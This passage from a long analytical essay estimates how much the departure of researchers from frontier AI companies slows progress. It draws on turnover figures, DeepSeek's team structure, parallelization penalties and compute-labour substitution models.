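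There is no good comparison group for measuring these losses. The economists who studied inventors' deaths could find thousands of similar people who had lost nobody, but only a few companies work at the frontier, and they hire each other's staff. If Shazeer's move makes Google's models one point worse and OpenAI's one point better, Google falls two points relative to OpenAI, so using OpenAI as the comparison would make Google's loss look twice as large as it is.

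The order of events also makes it hard to attribute a slowdown to the departures, since Google seems to have been in trouble already that spring. 钛媒体 reports that unnamed DeepMind staff thought the laboratory had fallen to third or fourth place, and that Google's teams were competing fiercely for chips while Google was selling computing capacity to Anthropic. If the chip shortage both slowed Gemini and drove people away, a slowdown after the departures would have happened without them. The same applies to OpenAI in 2024 if disappointing results with Orion made some people more willing to leave.

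Releases also reflect work done long before them. Someone who leaves in June has already influenced the model that comes out in October, and perhaps the one after that. An observer would have to wait a year or more for the loss of their ideas to show, but by then other people will have come and gone. In an extreme case, Zoph left OpenAI in September 2024, returned early in 2026 to run enterprise sales, and had left again by June, according to Kahn. Comparing models from before and after either departure would reveal little about his effect.

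Ordinary turnover is high enough to make the effect of any single departure hard to see. In 2025 the investment firm SignalFire estimated that Anthropic kept about 80% of its employees for two years, DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%, according to 钛媒体. If people leave at a steady rate, OpenAI loses 18% of its employees each year and Anthropic 11%. At such rates, a company with a thousand technical staff would lose between 100 and 200 of them in a normal year. The field makes frontier progress of 14 points a year with this turnover going on. However, the people who leave in a normal year are not the ones whose absence would slow progress most, and most of them go on to do similar work nearby.

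### A company's loss and the frontier's loss

If OpenAI's 700 signatories had gone to Microsoft in November 2023, OpenAI would have lost almost all its staff, but frontier progress would have slipped by perhaps a month or two. Microsoft already supplied the chips that OpenAI used and had broad rights to its technology, so after some weeks of confusion, the same people could have resumed much the same research there.

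Most real departures are smaller versions of this. Shazeer will oversee research on model architecture at OpenAI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Did Google's AI Ambitions Take A Hit Twice In A Week?* (2026), which is close to what he did at Google. 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026) reports that Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, two central contributors to AlphaFold 3, also joined Anthropic. This hurts Google, which loses a group used to working together, but it is better for the field than if the group had scattered, judging by the inventors who became more productive when they moved to a new firm with former collaborators.

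The field still loses the time researchers spend between jobs. If 18% of a company's researchers move to competitors in a year, and each does no research for two months, the loss is 3% of the company's research time that year. Noncompete periods of six to twelve months, like those at Google DeepMind, would raise that to between 9% and 18%.

But researchers who move take with them what they learned from failed experiments. This advances the frontier most when their new employer was missing something its rivals had already worked out and has enough compute to build on it.

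Moves from a leading company to a lagging one can slow frontier progress more than they seem to. For about ten months after its hiring campaign, Meta had no model near the top, so its recruits' work helped it catch up but didn't improve the best system in the world. More than twenty of those recruits had come from OpenAI, which was at the frontier. The index kept rising at about the same rate, so the loss can't have been large compared with everything else affecting progress. It was probably still larger than if the same people had moved between OpenAI and Anthropic.

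Founding a company takes people away from frontier research for longer. Anthropic released its first Claude model on 14 March 2023, the same day as GPT-4 and about two years after its founding. Anthropic took another year to reach first place on Chatbot Arena. During the first two years its founders had to raise money, hire staff and rebuild tools that OpenAI already had, which probably slowed frontier progress a little.

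In the long run, however, the departure of about a dozen people, which looked like a serious loss for OpenAI in 2021, quite possibly made AI advance faster. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic's models were at or near the top of every ranking mentioned here, and investors were paying for the chips of two large companies where there might have been one. Competition may also have made OpenAI move faster. The Atlantic reported in 2023 that OpenAI hurried to release ChatGPT partly because it had heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. If Anthropic's founders had stayed, OpenAI would have had more talent and less pressure, and nobody can work out which would have mattered more.

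Few start-ups turn out that way. 新智元 counts four co-founders who left Thinking Machines within a year, and Metz, Tulloch and Zoph all ended up at larger companies. None of the six highest-scoring models in late October 2026 came from Thinking Machines. Its founders had spent a year or more away from the companies with the most chips, and if their work there didn't contribute to anyone's best model, that time was lost to frontier research. David Silver, one of DeepMind's earliest employees, has since left to start Ineffable Intelligence, and it is far too early to know which pattern his company will follow.

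Competition also limits how far trouble at any one company can set back the frontier. On 27 October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' index with 58 points, and GPT-6 Astra had 57. If Anthropic had vanished that day, the best remaining model would have scored only one point lower. The loss would have grown over the following months, because OpenAI would have had one competitor fewer and nobody would have trained the next Claude. Still, with several companies this close together, the frontier can survive the collapse of its leader. Competition would give much less protection against a simultaneous departure from every company, which Coelho imagines.

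## DeepSeek and the effect of team size

OpenAI, Google and Meta are so large that it is hard to tell from their results how many people frontier work requires. DeepSeek is a more useful case. The head of a Chinese hedge fund founded it in Hangzhou in 2023, and in January 2025 its team of about two hundred people nearly caught up with OpenAI.

### The team and its core

DeepSeek's staff are easy to count because its technical reports list large numbers of them as authors. The report on V3, a language model released in December 2024, has 197 authors, according to *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), a study for Stanford's Hoover Institution. Of these, 148 worked on research and engineering, and most of the others labelled data or handled business and compliance. The report on the next generation, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), names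 270 people in research and engineering and 48 in business and compliance. DeepSeek's whole staff still numbered a few hundred in November 2026, according to *DeepSeek无人创业* (冯, 2026).

A smaller group seems to have done much of the central work. DeepSeek's first major reasoning model, R1, has 194 authors, and the company labelled 18 of them "core contributors". Zegart and Johnston also found that 31 of the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers appeared on all five. A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution counted 356 authors over seven papers, again with 31 on every one. This is weaker evidence of a small, stable core than it looks, because a group defined by appearing on every paper can't gain members. *DeepSeek-V4* also marks ten of its researchers and engineers as having left the company, including at least one of the 31.

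Zegart and Johnston dispute press descriptions of the team as young and untested. They point out that the core group's median citation count was 501, against 338 for the 265 people credited in OpenAI's report on the safety of o1, its first reasoning model. But that compares DeepSeek's core group with OpenAI's full author list. The median for all the DeepSeek authors they could trace was 249.

Their findings on where these people trained are more relevant to whether lost researchers could be replaced. Of 201 authors with known careers, 111 had studied and worked only at Chinese institutions, and 49 had spent any time at an American one, usually a single year. So a company could assemble a team close to the frontier without hiring from the few American companies already there. This makes it hard to believe that only a hundred people in the world know how to build such a model.

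### Chips, methods and borrowed ideas

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia chips in about two months for roughly $6 million. That figure covers only the final run. Zegart and Johnston cite experts who put the company's true compute costs closer to half a billion dollars. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 arithmetic operations and, speculatively, that o1 took ten times as many.

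DeepSeek remained short of chips. According to a leaked transcript summarised in 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), its founder told investors at a meeting in May 2026 that the company had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips and was chasing American companies with a twentieth of their compute. 李 and 温 (2026) report in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* that an institutional investor in DeepSeek confirmed the transcript.

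Many of DeepSeek's methods save compute. Its models are mixtures of experts, which use only a small part of the network for any given piece of text. The larger V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) but uses only 49 billion (3%) at a time. V4 also compresses what it stores about earlier text. With a million tokens (pieces of words) of earlier text, it needs 27% of the arithmetic and 10% of the memory that its predecessor needed.

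DeepSeek trained R1 with a form of trial and error called GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same problem, a program scores them, and training makes the above-average answers more likely. An older method uses a second large model to estimate how good an answer is. GRPO doesn't need that second model, which saves a lot of compute.

DeepSeek's headcount understates how many people its models depend on. *DeepSeek-V4* lists three main upgrades, and outsiders did much of the groundwork for two of them. One is Muon, the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters during training. Researchers outside the company developed it, and a rival, Moonshot, showed that it worked for large models. The other, a new way of connecting the model's layers, adapts a method from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic has also accused DeepSeek of training on Claude's answers.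 A few hundred people can apparently stay near the frontier while thousands of others advance it, but that doesn't mean the few hundred could advance it as fast alone.

### From level with o1 to well behind

R1 was about as good as o1 at mathematics and programming. It scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition exam for American school students, against 79.2% for o1, though it was four points behind on graduate-level science questions. DeepSeek had matched the best reasoning model on sale, but OpenAI had already announced a stronger one, o3.

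Since then, estimates of the gap have depended on who chose the tests. *DeepSeek-V4* puts the model three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning. In May 2026, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, put it eight months behind. V4 scored about the same as American models about two months old on the tests DeepSeek had picked, but did worse on tests DeepSeek had not reported, some of which used unpublished questions.

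The same disagreement recurred in the autumn. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026) reports that V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, against 83.4 for the leader. But in the October index from Artificial Analysis, which relies mostly on private tests, an updated V4.1 Flash scored 32 points, against 46 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 58 for the leader. The private tests are probably the better guide, and by that measure DeepSeek had fallen well behind. A chip shortage could explain this as easily as a small staff.

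### Long author lists and short ones

Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 has more than 3,000 authors, about eleven times as many as *DeepSeek-V4* lists in research and engineering. The Transformer and Chinchilla scaling, which may account for most of the measured algorithmic gains between 2017 and 2023, came from papers with eight and 22 authors respectively. DeepSeek also publishes papers by small teams, such as the five-author paper on its method for sharing work evenly among a model's experts.

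Large reports cover different kinds of work from papers about single ideas. Testing a new architecture may take a few people a few months, but a finished product also needs people to collect data, keep clusters running, check safety and serve customers. Companies also differ in whom they credit, so author lists are only a rough guide to team size.

The short lists show that finding a method that changes the field doesn't require a very large team. They don't prove that only those eight or 22 people could have had the idea. Thousands of other small groups published in the same years, and hardly anyone remembers most of their work. Once a method is found, other people have to make it work at scale. Eight people wrote the ByteDance paper on connecting layers, and DeepSeek's paper making the method stable enough for large models has twenty authors.

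### Why output grows more slowly than headcount

Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of an operating system at IBM, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later, a claim that became known as Brooks's law. Newcomers take up the time of the colleagues who teach them, some tasks can't be divided, and more people have to keep one another informed.

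A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten people form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. If every pair talked for ten minutes a week, each person would spend an hour and a half a week talking in the group of ten, and sixteen and a half hours in the group of a hundred.

Companies avoid this by dividing people into teams. Ten teams of ten, with only the leaders talking across teams, need 495 links, a tenth as many. But each leader is then the only connection between nine people and the rest of the company, so a leader's departure does more harm than anyone else's.

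Brooks's law also slows recovery from a departure. Suppose a company loses a hundred researchers and immediately hires a hundred more, each of whom takes up a fifth of an experienced colleague's time for three months. Teaching them takes five person-years away from research, in addition to the work the newcomers don't get done while they learn.

Economists often summarise these effects, together with the waste when two teams try the same thing, by modelling research output as proportional to headcount raised to a power below one. AI forecasters call the resulting loss of output per person the parallelization penalty. One common assumption is a power of 0.5, so four times as many researchers produce twice as much. On that assumption, other things being equal, a team of 3,000 would produce only 3.3 times as much as DeepSeek's 270. *'Humanity now stands on the eve of AGI'* (Hale, 2026) reported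 in June that DeepSeek planned to at least double every department. Doubling would raise its output by about 41% on the same assumption.

Nobody has measured the exponent well for a frontier company. The table shows the effect of departures for several values of the exponent, assuming the people who leave are typical of the staff.

| Exponent | Output lost if 10% leave | Output lost if 50% leave | Share who must leave to halve output |
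|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3% | 19% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 29% | 75% |
| 0.7 | 7% | 38% | 63% |
| 1 (no penalty) | 10% | 50% | 50% |

The formula doesn't account for who leaves or how fast. Unlike a company that was always half the size, one that loses half its staff in a week isn't organised for a smaller team and has projects nobody is running. The table therefore probably understates the harm in the first few months. Part of the penalty may also come from people waiting for the same chips, in which case its size depends on how much compute each researcher has.

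### Small teams and new directions

Large teams may also do a different kind of work from small ones. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. Like Li and colleagues in their study of breakthroughs, they used later citations to judge whether each one disrupted the work it drew on, by displacing it, or only developed it.

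The score is (*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b* + *c*), where *a* is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but not its sources, *b* the number that cite both, and *c* the number that cite only the sources. With 60, 20 and 20 papers in the three groups, the score is 0.4. As teams grew from one person to fifty, papers fell by 70 percentiles on this measure, software by 50 and patents by 30. Larger teams' papers still received more citations. Small teams drew on older and less popular work, and their own papers took longer to get noticed.

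Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli objected in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2024) that the score depends on how many references papers contain. If a paper cites 80 others instead of 20, a later author is more likely to cite at least one of the 80 as well, and the score drops towards zero even if the paper is just as original. Reference lists have lengthened over the decades while teams have grown, so Petersen and colleagues warn against correlating the score with team size. Wu and colleagues found that the pattern held when they compared papers by the same person in teams of different sizes. This rules out the explanation that original people simply prefer small teams, but it doesn't remove the problem with references.

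The size of the effect is doubtful, but its direction is plausible and consistent with the example of the Transformer. If the effect holds inside AI companies, losing members of small exploratory groups would do little damage to the next model and more to models several years away. Over Coelho's one-year period, the people who make existing methods work at scale may matter more than the people who invent new ones.

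### A large staff and a small core

With an exponent of 0.5, losing nine random people from R1's list of 194 authors would reduce output by 2.3%. But if everyone else's work depends on the 18 core contributors' decisions, so that output is proportional to the square root of the core's size, losing nine of those 18 would reduce output by 29%, more than twelve times as much.

The second figure is close to a worst case because it assumes that nobody could be promoted into the core. DeepSeek lost at least one of R1's core contributors before it published the V4 report, and V4.1 Flash still reached sixth place on LiveBench, the best position for any Chinese model since R1. But one departure, or even ten, is weak evidence of what would happen if half the core left together.

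DeepSeek's founder evidently worries about losing staff. 冯 reports that he told investors that keeping the team stable was the one interest the company could not compromise on. The company has since given share options to important and long-serving staff. Hiring may not do much to reduce its dependence on its core team. Tao (2026), in *DeepSeek to hire 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, applications*, reports that none of the about 150 posts DeepSeek advertised in September was in research.

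### How soon outsiders catch up

If a core group disappeared, rivals might still do its work. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek released a test version of its own reasoning model ten weeks later and R1 on 20 January 2025, just over four months after o1-preview. Google and Alibaba released reasoning models in the meantime, and Moonshot announced one on the same day as R1. Epoch AI also mentions AlphaFold 2, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months.

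DeepSeek took four months to follow OpenAI, but it may have needed much longer without OpenAI's example. Once o1 was out, everyone knew that the approach worked and was worth using their chips on. OpenAI had also been working on it for a long time. Reuters reported on an early version, then called Q*, in November 2023, and measured from that report, DeepSeek was 14 months behind. But DeepSeek had published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, so it was already heading in the same direction and might have got there within a year or so anyway.

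CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag allows a rough calculation of the effect of a much larger loss. If all research at the American frontier companies stopped and DeepSeek continued at its usual pace, it would take eight months to match the existing American models. It would then have four months of the year left to go beyond them, so the frontier would advance at a third of its normal speed over that year. With a six-month lag, it would advance at half speed. DeepSeek would probably be slower than this, because it would have fewer new ideas to borrow and no new American models to learn from. But other Chinese companies would be working too, and Moonshot was closer to the frontier in October.

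The sociologist Robert Merton, working with Elinor Barber, examined 264 cases in which several people made the same discovery independently. He reported in 1961 that 179 involved two discoverers, 51 involved three, and the rest involved more. The discoveries fell within a year of each other in only about a fifth of the cases, and were ten or more years apart in about a third. These gaps suggest that the next person was often too far behind to help within Coelho's twelve months.

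They may be too pessimistic for AI. Many of Merton's cases date from centuries when news travelled slowly and few people did research. His list also leaves out everyone who was close to a result and dropped it when they learned that somebody else had published it. A 1974 survey by Warren Hagstrom suggests there were many such people, since nearly two thirds of scientists said that others had published their results first at least once. AI has also had nearly simultaneous discoveries, such as the variational autoencoder, a method for generating images and other data, which two groups independently published within a month of each other in the winter of 2013–14.

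In a simple model, each group working on a problem has the same steady chance of solving it and would need twelve months on average alone. With *k* independent groups, the first solution takes 12/*k* months on average. Six groups take two months, so losing one adds only twelve days, while losing five adds ten months. Real groups read the same papers and tend to get stuck in the same places, so six of them are equivalent to fewer than six independent ones, and the first loss would add somewhat more than twelve days.

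## How far computing power can replace researchers

When researchers leave a company, it keeps its chips, so each remaining researcher has more compute. If research goes just as well with fewer people and more chips per person, the company loses little. But the remaining researchers may be too few to plan all the experiments the chips could run, in which case some of the compute is wasted.

### A formula for research effort

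Economists usually describe such trade-offs with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use one to model research at an AI company:

*F* = (γ*E*^ρ + (1 − γ)*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

d*A*/d*t* = θ*A*^φ*F*^λ

In the first line, *E* is experiment compute, *L* is labour, and *F* is the research effort they produce together. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labour, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. In the second line, *A* is the quality of the company's algorithms and d*A*/d*t* is how fast it improves. The constant θ fixes the units, φ determines whether past progress makes new ideas easier or harder to find, and λ, which is at most 1, is the parallelization penalty.

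When σ is infinite, ρ is 1 and *F* is γ*E* + (1 − γ)*L*. Compute and labour are then perfect substitutes, and a company with no researchers would still produce γ*E*. When σ is zero, *F* equals the smaller of *E* and *L*, both measured relative to a starting point where they are in balance. Compute and labour are then needed in fixed proportions, like buses and drivers, so if a tenth of the researchers leave, a tenth of the chips become useless. Economists call the inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

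The table shows what happens to *F* when compute stays the same and both inputs have equal weight.

| Elasticity σ | Loss if 10% leave | Loss if 50% leave | Share who must leave to halve *F* | *F* with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 10% | 50% | 50% | no gain |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 33% | 67% | 2 times as high |
| 0.87 | 5.2% | 30% | 73% | 88 times as high |
| 1 | 5.1% | 29% | 75% | no ceiling |
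| 2.58 | 5.1% | 27% | 85% | no ceiling |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 5% | 25% | 100% | no ceiling |

Most of the interest in σ comes from people who want to know whether vast numbers of AI agents could speed up research, and the last column shows that σ determines the answer. The effect of losing a tenth of the staff hardly depends on σ unless σ is very close to zero.

The weight on labour matters more, because at the starting point it equals labour's output elasticity. Cunningham and colleagues show that at a company that minimises its costs, this elasticity equals labour's share of spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. At that share, losing 10% of the labour would cut research effort by about 3.5%. If companies misjudge what researchers are worth, though, labour's share of spending reflects only the companies'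 beliefs about the elasticity.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that experiment compute alone drives algorithmic progress, which in effect sets the weight on labour to zero. The paper defends this assumption as plausible and as a simplification, which is reasonable for a forecast about chips. Taken literally, the assumption implies that a company could dismiss all its researchers and still improve its algorithms as fast as before.

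### What the companies' spending reveals

Randomly assigning staff and compute to research teams would be the cleanest way to measure σ, but it would be expensive. Whitfill and Wu instead looked at how compute per employee at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed with wages and compute prices between 2014 and 2024. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a company that doubles its compute per employee has a σ of 1, and one that quadruples it has a σ of 2.

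Little of the necessary data is public. Whitfill and Wu took headcounts from PitchBook, a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other staff. They found average pay in financial statements for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, and filled the gaps with job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. To estimate the price of compute, they divided the rental price of the chips each company was probably using by the number of operations those chips perform. They estimated training compute from Epoch AI's database of models and assumed that research always used a third as much, because a news report had given that ratio for OpenAI in 2024.

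The first estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, was 2.58, based on 27 observations. That makes the two strong substitutes. But a company that trains larger models may also need larger experiments. A second version therefore replaced raw compute with the number of experiments near the size of the largest training runs, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. The estimate dropped to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in this model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that research needs experiments and labour in fixed proportions, so more of one could not make up for less of the other.

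The same spending data can produce both results. Suppose wages stay the same, the price of an arithmetic operation halves, and a company responds by using four times as much compute per employee. Its spending on compute per employee doubles, so it seems able to substitute compute for people easily, with a σ of 2. Suppose also that its largest training run has grown eightfold in the meantime. An experiment of that size now costs four times as much, and the company runs half as many per employee. Because it cut back only by half when the price quadrupled, it seems to find experiments hard to replace with people, with a σ of 0.5. These numbers are invented, but the real ones moved in the same directions.

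The first estimate is fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, the estimate fell to 0.89, which makes the inputs mild complements, although they describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar. With equal weights, the first estimate also implies that a company with no researchers would still produce 32% of its normal research effort, which is implausible. Allowing for the size of training runs changed the answer, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right input.

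The second estimate stays near or below zero in every check, but the data behind it are worse. In the dataset, research compute is always a third of training compute, so the number of frontier-sized experiments a company can run never changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs about 10%, which makes the ratio of research to training compute nine to one instead of one to three. If the ratio were off by the same factor every year, σ would be unchanged, but the true ratio may well have shifted over a decade.

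Readers of an early version raised other problems. One calculated that the dataset implied only about $30 million of research compute for OpenAI over 2023 and 2024, although the company had spent at least $1 billion on research in 2024 alone. The two economists replied that σ would still be right if the size of the error were unrelated to relative prices, but agreed that the estimates deserved less trust. Another reader suspected that Anthropic would gain far more from extra researchers than from extra chips, and so wasn't minimising its costs. The economists accepted that fast hiring is costly and that large buyers of chips may get discounts, neither of which their equation includes.

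They also treat all labour as identical, which is the most serious limitation for Coelho's question because it concerns people who are far from typical. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. The cheapest test they propose is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. It would cost nothing extra to ask how much progress they would make with half as many researchers.

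### Many chips and few people

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a 2025 essay, compares two imaginary companies. NormalCorp has 4,000 researchers and engineers, 10 million Nvidia H100 chips and a year to work. SlowCorp has 800 staff, all only as good as the median employee of a frontier AI company, and one week to work. It has 500 million H100s, so both companies get about 10 million chip-years of computing.

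The essay's author guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved, and uses this to argue by symmetry that a company with far more and faster labour than today's companies would progress at least ten times faster. The comparison between SlowCorp and NormalCorp is also directly relevant to researchers leaving, because SlowCorp is a company that has kept its compute but lost nearly all its labour.

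SlowCorp has a fifth of the people for a fiftieth of the time, which is 1/250 of the labour, and makes at most a tenth of the progress. If progress is proportional to labour raised to some power, that power is at least 0.42, and losing half the staff would reduce progress by at least a quarter. These results are close to the figures in the table, though part of SlowCorp's shortfall comes from weaker staff and the short deadline rather than from the number of people.

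One reader objected that SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips per employee and would not know how to use them. Companies have developed their methods for roughly their current ratio of people to chips, and an ordinary training run takes longer than a week. If SlowCorp had always had few people and many chips, it would have invented more automatic ways of running experiments and would do much better. This weakens the essay's argument about automation, but not the comparison with a company that suddenly loses half its staff.

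Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that in the rest of the economy, estimates of substitution tend to be higher over longer periods, possibly because firms need time to find production methods that suit a new mix of inputs. The lower rows of the table are therefore probably too optimistic for Coelho's twelve months.

A deeper disagreement is about which experiments matter. The SlowCorp essay argues that research can use very different mixes of people and chips, since the compute available for AI research has grown more than ten-millionfold since 2012. One reader replied that the largest training runs had grown too, so the number of experiments near that size hadn't. On this view, chips limit a company to a few really informative experiments, however many people it employs. Many published ideas have worked in small models and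 then failed in large ones. One commenter guessed that companies typically test new methods at no less than a hundredth of the final scale.

Forethought is unconvinced that near-frontier experiments limit algorithmic progress. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years. If they were the limit, algorithmic progress should have slowed. The SlowCorp article adds that a company short of large experiments could train a smaller model and perfect its methods at that size. It might give up a factor of a thousand in training compute, equivalent to a bit more than four years of algorithmic progress at the usual pace.

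That reply works better for a company with a great many AI researchers and decades of thinking time than for one that has just lost staff and must release a competitive model within the year. If the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run limits its progress, most departures do little harm, unless the people leaving are those who choose the experiments and interpret the results.

### Many people and no extra chips

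In March 2024 Forethought asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to consider the opposite case, in which 30 digital copies replaced each employee of their company and each copy thought 30 times as fast, providing 900 times as much labour. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate, with enough extra to run the copies.

They expected AI progress to become roughly 2 to 20 times as fast. The most cautious thought three years of progress would take two, and the most optimistic thought sixty years would take three. Most said the main obstacle was the time experiments take to run. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for chips.

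They disagreed most about how much better a company could use the compute it had. Two thought that better-designed experiments would speed up the experimental part of a project by only 10–15%, while two others expected it to go two to five times as fast. One doubted that even near-perfect planning would be much better than what competent researchers already do. Another believed that a few experiments produce most of the value, so choosing experiments better would help enormously.

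The interviews also suggest that coding time usually limits small experiments, while compute limits large ones. One researcher described fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model for a particular purpose, as limited more by talent than by compute. Small experiments and fine-tuning would therefore suffer first if people left, at least where AI agents can't take over the coding. Small experiments can miss some useful methods, however, such as training on people's ratings of a model's answers, which works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-2.

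With equal weights in the production function, the guess that 900 times as much labour would make research twice as fast implies an elasticity (σ) of about 0.5, and the guess that it would make research twenty times as fast implies about 0.93. The true values may be somewhat higher, because the researchers were estimating the speed of AI progress as a whole, including the part from larger training runs. Although the guesses differ tenfold about the effect of adding labour, they imply almost the same slowdown if half the researchers left, 33% with the lower σ and 30% with the higher.

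The sample is very small, with five people from the interviewers' own professional networks, and Forethought thinks they best represent researchers who expect fast progress. But estimates from other industries point the same way. Forethought reports that economists' values for ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which corresponds to an elasticity between about 0.45 and 0.87. It considers most of these too low for AI, where ideas can be tested at a small scale in a way that a factory's can't, and settles on a likely range of 0.83 to 1. If labour and compute have equal weight, the loss from halving the staff would be roughly a third at any of these values.

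### Losing a tenth of the coding staff

The AI Futures Model, the source of the estimate that the best researcher in a thousand has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste, splits researchers' work in two. Coding labour and experiment compute together determine experiment throughput, the rate at which a company gets through experiments. Research taste then multiplies the result. Throughput has the form

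*X* = (½*L*^(0.5ρ) + ½*E*^(0.65ρ))^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.155

where *L* is now coding labour only. The exponent of 0.5 is the parallelization penalty, 0.65 allows for diminishing returns to compute, and ρ corresponds to an elasticity of 0.87. The equal weights are an assumption made here to keep the example simple.

If 10% of the coding staff leave and compute stays the same, experiment throughput falls by 2.6%. *L* falls from 1 to 0.9, and its square root, 0.949, raised to the power −0.155 is 1.0082. Averaging this with 1, for the unchanged compute, gives 1.0041, and raising that to the power 1/(−0.155) gives 0.974. The loss would be 1.7% if labour had a weight of one third, and 3.5% if it had a weight of two thirds.

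By the same formula, the company would need 8.5% more experiment compute to restore its throughput without the missing coders. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and at that rate the increase would take 25 days. If half the coding staff left, throughput would fall by 16%, and the company would need 76% more compute, or almost six months of growth. Most of those chips would have arrived anyway, so the company would still reach each level of throughput 25 days late in the first case and almost six months late in the second.

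*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that accounting for the computing power needed for experiments pushed back the forecast date for superhuman AI coders by about a year. An earlier model by some of the same forecasters had left this factor out.

The example assumes that the coders who leave are typical. If the 10% with the best taste left instead, the average taste of those remaining would be about 11% lower, given the spread the forecasters assume. Research effort would fall by the same 11%, on top of the loss in throughput. In this model, extra chips cannot restore lost taste.

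A smooth exponent may also be the wrong way to describe coordination. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats research as limited by whichever is scarcer, the people and chips or the means of dividing up their work and combining the results. If coordination is scarcer, a company could lose some ordinary coders without slowing its research, but losing the people who organise the work would slow it in proportion to the loss. The author thinks that people and chips have usually been scarcer.

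### How much progress comes from better algorithms

Less research effort slows only the part of frontier progress that comes from better algorithms, as long as enough people remain to keep the training runs going. *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts* measured this part by having more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers do professional tasks with the help of different AI models. Each year of progress in frontier models reduced task time by about 8%. More training compute accounted for 56% of the improvement and better algorithms for 44%.

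Estimates of algorithmic efficiency give similar shares. The threefold and tenfold yearly gains used in the first rough check on Coelho's question give shares of 41% and 59%. Cunningham and colleagues list two more estimates, 2.5-fold a year for pretraining at frontier scale and 3.5-fold a year for all stages of training. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage. The same calculation gives shares of 36% and 44% for these estimates. The tenfold estimate includes recent reasoning models, whose gains come largely from later stages of training, so the share may have risen since 2024.

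The estimates vary partly because companies with better algorithms also tend to have more compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) deals with this by comparing models of different sizes from families that share the same algorithms and data. Any difference in ability within a family must come from compute. Once that effect is known, the remaining yearly improvement counts as algorithmic progress.

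Even a perfect measurement of this kind can overstate researchers' contribution. In the experiments for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the smaller improvements since 2017 brought modest gains that didn't grow with scale. Their effects also overlapped. Combined with the switch to the Transformer, they made a small model 7.9 times as efficient, while multiplying the separate effects would have predicted 21.7 times. Most of the measured progress at large scale came from the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling, whose advantage grows with compute. The statistics count that growth as algorithmic progress, but it would continue even if many researchers left, because it needs only more chips.

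If algorithms account for 44% of frontier progress, the 2.6% fall in throughput from losing a tenth of the coding staff would slow that progress by about 1.1%, leaving the field four days behind after a year. If every frontier company lost the 10% of its researchers with the best research taste, and those researchers also did a tenth of the coding, the delay after a year would be about three weeks.

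## AI agents that do researchers' work

Companies can also use their chips to run AI agents, which write code, start experiments and analyse the results. A company that loses researchers can use agents to do some of their work without hiring anyone. But people still tell agents what to work on, and one person may now direct as much work as a small team used to do. Losing that person could do more damage than it would have before agents existed.

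### What agents do at Anthropic and OpenAI

By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few percent in early 2025. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warns that counting lines almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

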